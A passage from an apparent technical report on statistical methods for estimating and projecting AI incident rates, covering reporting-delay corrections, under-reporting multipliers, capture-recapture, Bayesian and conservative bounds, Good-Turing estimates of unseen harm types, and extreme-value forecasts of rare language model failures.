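Between the first and second months, the combined count for January and February grew from 22 to 33, a factor of 1.5. Between the second and third months, January's count grew from 15 to 18, a factor of 1.2. The analyst multiplies February's 18 by 1.2 and March's 8 by both factors. Adding January's 18 gives a projected total of 54 incidents. Of these, 44 are already known, so the reserve covers the other ten.

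The method becomes unreliable when the speed of reporting changes. If the developer starts an automated search in March, that month's incidents surface sooner, and the old factors overstate how many are still missing. The method also relies too heavily on counts from recent periods. A March count of zero, for example, would produce an estimate of zero for March, whatever the factors. Inverse weighting of Model M's incidents has the same weakness, since it is effectively a chain-ladder calculation that uses an assumed delay curve instead of measured factors.

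The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method, which two actuaries published in 1972, reduces the influence of recent periods on the estimate. It keeps the recorded count and adds an estimate of the missing incidents, based on a rate chosen beforehand. Model M has had 720 million conversations. If each is weighted by the chance that an incident in it would have surfaced by now, given the six-week delays, they add up to about 311 million. The other 409 million are still effectively unobserved. If Model M's predecessor caused one incident per 100 million conversations and we use that rate, about four incidents are missing and the estimated total is ten.

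That stability is useful only if the prior rate is about right. If Model M actually causes one incident per 20 million conversations, there have been about 36 incidents, but the method would estimate about 20 on average. A predecessor's rate is least reliable when the new model has abilities the predecessor lacked.

The Cape Cod method needs no prior because it estimates the rate from the incident record. Six incidents in an effective 311 million conversations is a rate of one per 52 million, which implies about 14 incidents in all. The method assumes that the rate was constant across the 12 weeks, so it can't show whether the rate changed.

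| Method | Incidents in weeks 1–12 | The same if the week-11 incident had not surfaced | Projection for weeks 13–52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded count | 6 | 5 | 40 |
| Inverse weighting | 17.1 | 10.6 | 114 |
| Cape Cod | 13.9 | 11.6 | 93 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson | 10.1 | 9.1 | 67 |

For a single new model, Cape Cod is probably the best default of the three corrections. It doesn't require a predecessor, and it weights all incidents equally, regardless of date. Its estimate still depends on the delay curve, and all three estimates have a large statistical error because they come from six incidents.

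### Incidents that nobody ever reports

Correcting for reporting delays adds only the incidents that will eventually be reported. If half of all incidents are never reported, Model M's count of 17 should be 34. The share that is never reported can vary widely, as it does in other industries.

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that doctors and patients failed to report a median of 94 percent of the side effects of medicines. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Correcting a count means multiplying it by about 17 if 94 percent of cases are missing, but by less than 6 if 82 percent are missing and by 50 if 98 percent are.

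Reporting is much more complete in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US regulator's reporting systems, which would mean a multiplier of 1.1. For Model M's 17 incidents, the wildlife figure gives an estimated total of 19, and the median drug figure gives about 285.

Neither multiplier comes from AI systems, but the drug figure is probably the closer analogy for harms such as bad medical advice. A patient who gets worse after taking a drug or following a chatbot's advice might have gotten worse anyway. A pilot who hits a goose usually knows what happened, and the cause is also often easier to see when an agent deletes a company's files.

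#### Comparing two lists

When two organizations record incidents separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose Model M's developer has logged four of the six incidents, a news database lists four, and two are on both lists. The developer caught two of the database's four incidents, which suggests that it catches half of all incidents. Its own four would then be half the total, so the total is eight. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the estimate is

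N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With counts this small, the estimate is very unstable. If the lists had contained four and three incidents with only one in common, they would still have covered six incidents in total, but the estimate would have been 12.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Serious incidents break this assumption because they tend to appear on both. Suppose there are 100 incidents, half severe and half minor, and two lists that each include 80 percent of the severe ones and 10 percent of the minor ones. Each list has 45 incidents and they share about 32 or 33, so the formula gives an estimate of 62. The other 38 are nearly all minor incidents that were unlikely to be on either list. The estimate is also too low if a developer searches its logs because of a news story, or if the same obstacle hides an incident from everyone,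 such as when the victim of a break-in hasn't noticed it.

Matching errors, by contrast, can raise the estimate. If the two lists describe one event so differently that the analyst treats it as two, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows. A developer can avoid some of these problems by planting artificial incidents in its logs and measuring what share its monitoring finds. This tests detection inside the company, but not whether a victim would recognize the model's role or report it.

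### A check against California's crash reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few uses of AI where researchers can compare a public incident database with a mandatory record. California requires companies that test these cars to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on submissions and news coverage.

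The database contained 75 relevant incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports. The average reporting delay was 170 days, ten times the median on the fitted curve, so a few very late reports account for much of the average. Fifty-seven percent of the months had no incidents. Since 2019 the database has had between zero and four incidents a month, compared with up to 22 collisions a month in the California record.

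The team first checked whether the two monthly counts rose and fell together. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Shifting the database's counts by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Delay was therefore not the main reason for the mismatch.

The team then used the level and recent trend of each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Rare and Mitigated". The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the possible improvement:

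κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so 0.062 is close to none. The two series were bound to disagree in 46 of the 85 months of overlap that the paper counts (its stated dates cover only 74), because the database had no incidents in those months. The method puts such months in a phase called "No Evidenced Occurrence", which never applied to California because companies there reported at least one collision every month. In the remaining 39 months the series agreed about 13 times, which is still poor but better than the kappa suggests, since chance would have produced about eight agreements.

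The two records also differ in coverage. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas, whose drivers were supposed to be supervising. The comparison therefore shows that media-based counts can't substitute for a crash record, but it doesn't measure what share of California's crashes the database missed.

News coverage can move in the opposite direction from harm. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Over the next six months, Cruise's collisions in the state record fell to nearly zero, but the database's standardized risk score was higher than in the six months before.

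The trend also depended on which date the team used. It was downward when they counted by the date of the news reports, but upward when they counted by the date of the incident, with the expected count rising 44 percent every 37 months. Neither trend accounts for the growth in miles driven. Counting by incident date also made the series much less erratic, with a variance only 1.2 times its mean, close to the ratio of 1 in a Poisson process.

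#### What expert reading recovered

The team then used its knowledge of the industry to interpret the incident descriptions, without the state's crash data. It excluded the Tesla incidents and those outside California and looked for changes in who was operating cars there. It found three: Waymo's first incident in the state in February 2016, Cruise's expansion as shown by a June 2022 crash, and Cruise's exit after October 2023.

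The paper matches the last two to shifts that a statistical method found in the state record. The nearest of those shifts are in December 2021 and August 2023, about six months and two months off. When applied to the database alone, the same method missed both shifts but found two of the state record's other three.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for expert judgment, because the experts wrote the paper themselves and already knew what had happened to Cruise. As the paper acknowledges, they also identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in the danger per mile. The exercise suggests that reading six incident reports closely may reveal a change in deployment that their dates alone would not, but it provides no way to turn six incidents into a rate.

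The paper's other case was deepfakes, where no mandatory record exists. From 296 incidents, the team found a shift to higher risk in March 2022 that lasted for the remaining 43 months of data. The team adjusted for exposure using the number of stars developers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The shift persisted when the team varied the calculation's settings, but that shows only that the calculation is stable. The self-driving case, where the results could be checked, shows that a similar calculation can produce misleading results.

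### Forecasting reports instead of harm

An analyst could skip these corrections and forecast the database's totals directly. A statistical model published in November 2025 does this with a Poisson regression on annual counts. It projects about 1,900 recorded incidents in 2030 (90 percent range roughly 1,250 to 2,500), up from about 300 in 2025.

The method is reasonably accurate over short ranges. Using only earlier data, it predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The actual totals were 98, 149 and 215, so every prediction was too low, by 5 to 19 percent. The forecasters adjusted the width of the range until it covered all three years, so those years can't be used to test whether the range is reliable. The method also prevents the projected count for any category from falling, so it can't predict improvement.

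Even an accurate forecast of the total would be little help in estimating harm, because the recorded count is the product of exposure, the incident rate and the share of incidents that enter the database. The projected sixfold increase could mean that people use AI six times as much and nothing else changes. It could also mean that harm stays the same while the share on record rises from 5 to 30 percent, or that harm grows twelvefold while that share halves. A regulator would want to respond very differently to each of these cases.

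The forecasters suggest adding a correction for reporting delay. The AI Incident Database has kept weekly copies of its records since March 2021, so a researcher could measure the delays by checking when each incident first appeared. This would improve the count for recent months but would not reveal incidents that never reached the database.

### What developers must report

Reporting laws address the third obstacle, and only for some incidents. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. These include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents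 without undue delay.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower group of "critical safety incidents" at developers of the largest models. These include deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report.

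Most of the incidents in an early projection would fall below the American thresholds. The false police tip injured nobody, so it would probably not have qualified in either state. Even if it had, the deadlines would have started when Anthropic discovered the tip, after 72 of the 83 days had passed. Anthropic then took nine days to inform the police, which would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

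Incidents can also go unreported under these laws because the developer can't see them. Matias and Zhang note that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can see little of what happens after release. They propose collecting reports from every company in the supply chain. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that there is no common standard for what an incident report should contain. Wei and Heim found a similar conflict in older industries, where the threat of fines discourages the voluntary reports that help people learn from mistakes. They suggest running separate systems for learning and enforcement.

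Outsiders will see little of what developers do report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests and has the state's emergency services office publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027. Outsiders can't use a yearly total to correct for reporting delays, because it doesn't show when each incident happened or when the developer found it. They also can't match the reports against a second list without details of individual incidents.

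Voluntary disclosure has similar limits. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organizations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds for omitting names, but they don't apply to dates. A developer could publish the model version and the dates each incident happened, was discovered and was reported, without identifying the victim.

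## Estimating a rate from few incidents or none

Even if the record included every incident, six would be a small number to base a projection on. At the same true rate, Model M could easily have caused three or ten incidents in its first 12 weeks. An analyst therefore needs the range of rates that could plausibly have produced six. The calculations below assume a constant rate; a later section covers rates that change over time.

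### The range around six incidents

Six incidents in 720 million conversations is a rate of 8.3 per billion. To put a range around it, the analyst uses the Poisson formula to find the rates at which six incidents would not be too unlikely. The chance of six or fewer incidents falls to 2.5 percent when the expected number rises to 13.06, and the chance of six or more falls to 2.5 percent when the expected number drops to 2.20. Dividing these expected numbers by 720 million gives a range of 3.1 to 18 incidents per billion conversations.

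Statisticians call this an exact 95 percent confidence interval. If analysts used this procedure on many models, at least 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate. For weeks 13 to 52, the interval implies an expected number between 15 and 87, with a central estimate of 40.

The interval accounts for chance but not for missing reports. The Cape Cod correction for late reports put Model M's rate at one incident per 52 million conversations, or 19 per billion, which is just outside the interval. An analyst who accepts that correction should recalculate the interval using the effective exposure of 311 million conversations instead of 720 million, which gives a range of 7 to 42 per billion.

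### When nothing has happened yet

Suppose Model M had reached the end of week 12 without an incident. Dividing zero by 720 million gives a rate of zero, which is almost certainly too low. But high rates are still implausible, because they would probably have caused an incident by now. When the expected number is m, the chance of no incidents is e^(−m). This falls to 5 percent when

m = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

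so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is three divided by the exposure. This is the rule of three. For Model M the limit is 4.2 incidents per billion conversations, which would mean 20 incidents in weeks 13 to 52. Twelve weeks without an incident therefore can't rule out 20 in the next 40 weeks.

The rule also works for a single kind of harm that hasn't occurred, even if others have. If an analyst lists 20 kinds of harm and none has occurred, the limit of 4.2 per billion applies to all 20 together, so they shouldn't add up 20 limits.

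### Adding prior knowledge

An analyst usually knows something about a model before its release, for example from tests or its predecessor's record. With Bayesian methods, the analyst expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the incident record to get a posterior distribution.

The most convenient prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. It works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a incidents in b conversations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the update rule. After x incidents in t conversations, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t, so the mean rate is

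(a + x) / (b + t)

The Jeffreys prior, a common choice for analysts with little prior information, sets a to one-half and b to zero. Model M's six incidents then give a mean rate of 6.5 per 720 million conversations, or about 43 incidents in the next 4,800 million. The standard deviation of that projection is about 18. It would be 6.6 if the analyst knew the rate exactly, so most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the rate rather than from Poisson scatter.

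Other priors give these projections for weeks 13 to 52:

| Prior | a | b (millions of conversations) | After six incidents | After no incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 43 | 3.3 |
| Uniform (all rates equally likely) | 1 | 0 | 47 | 6.7 |
| A predecessor with ten incidents in a billion conversations | 10 | 1,000 | 45 | 28 |
| Strong belief that the model is very safe | 1 | 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

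The first three projections are within 10 percent of one another after six incidents but differ by a factor of eight after none. With no incidents, the numerator comes entirely from the prior, so even the Jeffreys and uniform priors, which are both meant to express ignorance, give projections that differ by a factor of two.

The last row shows how a confident prior can mislead. The projection is only three incidents in 40 weeks, though the model has just caused six in 12 weeks. Under that prior, the chance of six or more incidents in the first 12 weeks was about one in 11 million. An analyst who gets such a result should discard the prior rather than average it with the data.

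### Why testing can't establish a very low rate

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software for aircraft and other systems where failures can kill people. They argued that no feasible amount of testing could show that a program met regulators' standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

Using the uniform prior, they calculated the chance that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours:

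R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, a program has an even chance of surviving for as long again as it already has. It would therefore need a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of testing without a failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion hours. If Model M had caused no incidents in its first 720 million conversations, the formula would give it only a 13 percent chance of causing none in the next 4,800 million.

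A stronger prior helps, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on the prior. In one of the paper's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. One prior that allows this conclusion gives the program a 46 percent chance before the test, so the 1,000 hours without failure add only four percentage points.

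A developer's good record adds little evidence that its next product will meet the target. If n earlier products all met it and the assessor starts with no knowledge of the developer's success rate, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 86 percent after five successes, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

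Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system fails on average once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also considered fixing each bug as it was found and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the fitted trend reached the target only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

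In the best-known version of the argument, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) asks how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate a death rate no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. The arithmetic is still valid, but the conclusion that fleets could not cover such distances is out of date. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that self-driving cars drove about 187 million miles in the US in 2025 alone, although those miles were split among several companies and software versions.

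Measuring a rate precisely takes even more exposure than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. At its estimated rate, Model M would cause 96 incidents in 11.5 billion conversations, but the developer plans to retire it after 5.5 billion.

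Testing before release can't settle the question for Model M either. If the developer ran a million realistic test conversations, a model with a rate of 8.3 incidents per billion conversations would produce no incidents 99.2 percent of the time. Showing that the rate was below 8.3 per billion would take 360 million conversations without an incident. Some researchers therefore use the probabilities of a model's answers instead of counting incidents. Real users have that many conversations with the model in less than nine weeks, but they are exposed to the risk of harm.

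Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the basic argument held. They said the limit depends on the system and the evidence available, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed number. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main constraint then became doubts about the test setup and about whatever judged the results. The same would apply to a developer that simulated 360 million conversations and had another model grade them. If the grader missed half the harmful answers, the true upper bound on their rate would be twice the calculated one, however many conversations the developer simulated.

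### What safe operation does support

Developers know something about a system before they release it, so the uniform prior is too pessimistic for a carefully built one. But to specify a full prior distribution, the analyst must say exactly how likely each rate is, which nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the analyst states only a few defensible beliefs and derives the worst conclusion consistent with them.

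Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car's fatality rate is at most ε, a goal 100 times better than the human rate. The other 10 percent could be anywhere above ε. If the assessor wants to claim that the rate is below some limit p, the worst case puts all of that 10 percent just above p, where the claim is false but a long run without deaths is still fairly likely. After n miles without a death, the odds that the claim is true are at least

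(0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε))

95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. If p is the human fatality rate, reaching those odds takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles.

For Model M, let the goal ε be 0.1 incidents per billion conversations, and suppose again that the first 720 million conversations brought no incidents. An assessor who began 90 percent confident that the model meets this goal could claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1.1 per billion. Starting at 50 percent confidence would give a bound of 4.2 per billion, which happens to match the rule of three, and starting at 10 percent would give 7.2.

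Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, ask a more practical question: how likely is a system to get through a given amount of future use without a mishap? Their starting belief is the probability that the system has no dangerous flaw at all. The worst alternative is a flaw rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear later. For Model M without incidents, the different starting points give these results:

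| Starting point | Chance of no incidents in weeks 13–52 |
|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 13% |
| Jeffreys prior | 36% |
| 50% belief that the rate is zero | At least 63% |
| 90% belief that the rate is zero | At least 93% |

These results support gradual deployment, because a developer could control the risk by slowing the growth in use. An operator who is 92 percent sure that the model has no flaw can be 95 percent confident that future use five times as large as past use will bring no incident. For Model M, that is 3,600 million conversations, or 30 weeks at the constant use planned after week 12. If use kept growing as it did in the first 12 weeks, those conversations would take about 17 weeks.

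#### The assumptions behind it

The weakest assumption for a chatbot is the belief in a rate of zero. Bishop and colleagues consider a zero rate plausible for simple, well-verified safety systems, such as one that brakes when a heavy mining truck approaches an obstacle, but generally not for the complex controls of cars on public roads. It is surely even less plausible for a general-purpose model.

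The method also works if the assessor believes that the rate is very low but not zero, though heavy use then limits how confident the assessor can be that no incidents will occur. At 0.1 incidents per billion, Model M would cause an expected 0.48 incidents in weeks 13 to 52, so the assessor could never put the chance of none above 62 percent, however long the model had already run safely.

The system and its use must also stay the same. Zhao and colleagues considered an updated car replacing one that had driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the update didn't make the car less safe, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed. The last figure is so high because the assessor's only reason to trust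 the new version is the comparison with the old one. Companies update chatbots every few weeks, so this may be the hardest condition to meet.

A single mishap refutes the belief that the rate is zero, so Bishop and colleagues' method then gives no support for further use. Zhao and colleagues' version can handle a few failures, but its results change greatly when they occur. In one of their examples, supporting a claim after one death takes about one billion miles with standard priors and 3.9 billion with the conservative method. Much of the difference comes from assuming that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. The worst case puts the assessor's 90 percent belief at that floor, where even one death would be nearly impossible. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would cut the 3.9 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, although no assessor could tell the two floors apart by observation.

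Cautious arithmetic also does not make up for a vague record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. The equivalent for Model M would be a log that lists six incidents without describing them.

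### When one flaw causes several incidents

All of these calculations assume that incidents are independent, but a single flaw can cause many of them. The assumption still holds if the flaw is permanent and users trigger it separately, by chance. The incidents then follow a Poisson process, and six incidents from one flaw provide as much information about the rate as six with different causes. The assumption fails when flaws come and go, as bad updates do, because each flaw causes a batch of incidents and the future total depends on how many new flaws appear.

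A rough correction is to square the number of incidents and divide by the sum of the squared batch sizes. Suppose a bad update caused three of Model M's incidents and the other three had separate causes. The six incidents then provide about as much information as 36 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3 independent ones. Scaling up the exact interval for three incidents gives a range of 1.7 to 24 per billion conversations, instead of 3.1 to 18. If one update caused all six, the range would be 0.2 to 46.

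A period without incidents is also weaker evidence when incidents come in batches, because the rule of three then limits the number of batches rather than the number of incidents. If each batch averages five incidents, the upper limit for Model M rises from three incidents to 15, or 21 per billion conversations. At that rate, there could be up to 100 incidents in weeks 13 to 52.

The usual model for clustered counts is the negative binomial distribution. In this model the expected count is itself random and varies from one period to the next according to a gamma distribution, with Poisson scatter on top. If the average count is m, the variance is

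m + m² / r

where a smaller r means stronger clustering. An average of 40 incidents has a standard deviation of 6.3 without clustering and 29 if r is 2. The Bayesian projection of 43 incidents also follows a negative binomial distribution, with r equal to 6.5, but there the extra variance comes from the analyst's ignorance of a constant rate. If the rate also varies, the projection should be wider still.

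Model M's record provides almost no information about r. The model never had two incidents in one week, so there is no sign of bursts, but 12 weeks is too short to rule out a rare burst later. The records of several earlier models would give a better estimate of r, if those models had similar kinds of flaws.

Researchers who test AI agents have a similar problem when they create many test cases from one original task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from workplace agents, handles it by resampling its 76 original tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the cases from each task together. Treating the cases as independent would usually make the results look more precise than they are. An analyst could resample a deployed model's flaws the same way, but four flaws are too few for this to be useful. For systems with few or no failures, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated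 Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference by adding a second unknown, the chance that a failure is followed immediately by another.

### Kinds of harm that haven't occurred yet

So far Model M's six incidents have counted as one kind of harm. Suppose the developer looks more closely and finds four kinds: three wrong drug doses, one leaked password, one piece of ruinous tax advice and one defamatory biography. The developer can work on those four, but would also like to know how likely the next incident is to be of a new kind.

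The Good-Turing estimate, named after the codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this by counting the kinds that have occurred exactly once. Set aside each incident in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other five. The drug doses would still be familiar, but the password, the tax advice and the biography would each be new. Three of the six incidents would therefore have been surprises, so the estimated chance that the next one is of a new kind is

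N₁ / n = 3 / 6 = 1/2

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of incidents.

Suppose each incident is of kind i with probability p_i. After n incidents, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is, on average, Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is Σ n p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Dividing that by n gives almost the same expression, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n, so the analyst can estimate the chance from the number of kinds seen once, without knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

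Model M's estimated rate is one incident per 120 million conversations. With a one-half chance that the next incident is of a new kind, we should expect about one new kind per 240 million conversations. At 120 million conversations a week, that is about one every two weeks at first. The pace should slow as more kinds occur, but six incidents are too few to show how quickly.

With so few incidents, the estimate of one-half is shaky. Three very different situations could have produced the same record:

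| True situation | Chance of three incidents of one kind and three single ones | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|
| Only four kinds exist: one causes half of all incidents and the others a sixth each | 9% | 0 |
| One kind causes half of all incidents, and the rest are almost all different | 31% | 1/2 |
| One kind causes a quarter of all incidents, and the rest are almost all different | 13% | 3/4 |

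The record fits the middle row best, but not by enough to exclude the others. The developer can't tell from six incidents whether it has already seen every kind of harm or whether most future incidents will involve new kinds.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst categorizes incidents. If the tax advice and the drug doses both count as "bad advice", only two kinds have occurred exactly once and the estimate falls to one-third. If the three drug errors involved different drugs and the analyst separates them, each of the six incidents is the only one of its kind and the estimate rises to 100 percent. The analyst should fix the categories before looking at the incidents, ideally so that each one needs a different safeguard.

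Selective reporting can bias the estimate too. Journalists are more likely to cover the first case of a new harm than the tenth case of a familiar one. If the record leaves out repeats, too many kinds of harm will appear to have occurred only once, and the estimate will be too high.

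## Extrapolating to failures not yet seen

A developer can't realistically run and grade the 360 million test conversations that Model M would need. The developer can run a few thousand queries (single requests to the model), and each can reveal more than whether one answer was good or bad. Suppose a model answers two questions about drug doses correctly, but would get the first wrong once in a thousand tries and the second once in a trillion. The model is much closer to failing on the first question, but a test that asks each question once gives both answers the same mark.

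In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close each query came to failure and used the riskiest queries to forecast what would happen with up to about a thousand times as many.

### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a specified bad behavior. An analyst can estimate this probability by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers, but that is slow if the probability is one in a million.

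There is a shortcut for calculating the chance that a language model will produce an exact sentence. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives that chance, even if it is as small as 10⁻³⁰. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their tests. But a model can word the same bad advice in many ways, and the calculation covers only one of them.

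Elicitation probabilities within one test can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the team converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A query that fails once in a million tries scores −2.6, one that fails once in a thousand scores −1.9, and one that fails half the time scores 0.4.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest queries

The next step uses extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-500-years flood from a century of river levels. Its central theorem is about the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three shapes, if it converges at all. The Fréchet shape arises when extreme values become rarer only slowly, and the Weibull shape when there is a hard upper limit. The Gumbel shape covers many cases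 in between, including draws from a normal distribution. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that estimators based on the theory use only the few observations extreme enough to be relevant.

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape. They justify it by an analogy with how models improve during training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts work. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

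S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

For high scores the inner term is tiny, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny. The logarithm of S is therefore almost a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The analyst fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so the forecast for n queries is

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability, p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

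In the paper's main example, the team measures how the elicitation probability grows from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent of 1,000 test queries. It then extends the line to the top 0.001 percent, the level of the riskiest query in 100,000.

Model M's developer could do the same with 1,000 health questions drawn at random from real use. Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 490 million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1.2 million. The line through these two points has a = −6.46 and b = −23.9, so each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the top score by 0.36.

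| Number of questions | Score of the riskiest | Its chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −3.00 | 1 in 490 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.64 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.28 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.93 | 1 in 950 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | −0.50 | 1 in 5 |

If the developer asked each of the 1,000 questions once, it would almost certainly see no bad answers. But the line implies that a billion questions would include one that the model gives a bad answer to about a fifth of the time.

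### The worst query and the total

The riskiest query matters most when a single failure would be a catastrophe. A lifetime projection needs the expected number of failures, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities of all the queries. On Model M's line, the average elicitation probability is

∫₀¹ exp(−40.8 u^0.155) du ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁸

where u is a question's rank as a share of all questions, with the riskiest near zero. A billion questions would therefore produce about 69 bad answers, of which only some would lead to harm.

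The riskiest question accounts for 0.2 of those 69. About two-thirds come from questions that the model gets wrong between once in 55 tries and once in 8,000. Such questions are so uncommon that a test of 1,000 would probably include none, so the total depends on the extrapolation as much as the worst case does. The slope of a line through ten points can easily be off by 0.07. If the top score rose by 0.29 with each tenfold increase instead of 0.36, the total would be 27 instead of 69.

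Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure across all queries, can be high even when the risk from any single query is tiny. For a million queries to Model M, it is about 7 percent. For a billion, it is practically 100 percent, and it would still be if the expected number of bad answers were 690 instead of 69. Aggregate risk is therefore useful for estimating whether any failure will happen, but not for counting failures in a heavily used model.

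### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Using Claude models from 2024, the team fitted the line to the highest scores among 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecast with the actual values for larger sets. As a baseline, the team fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

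| Quantity forecast | Average error of the line | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. An error that large would make a lifetime projection useless, but it hardly matters for probabilities far below one in a trillion, as many of these were. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when the team extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. A minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. The line's forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

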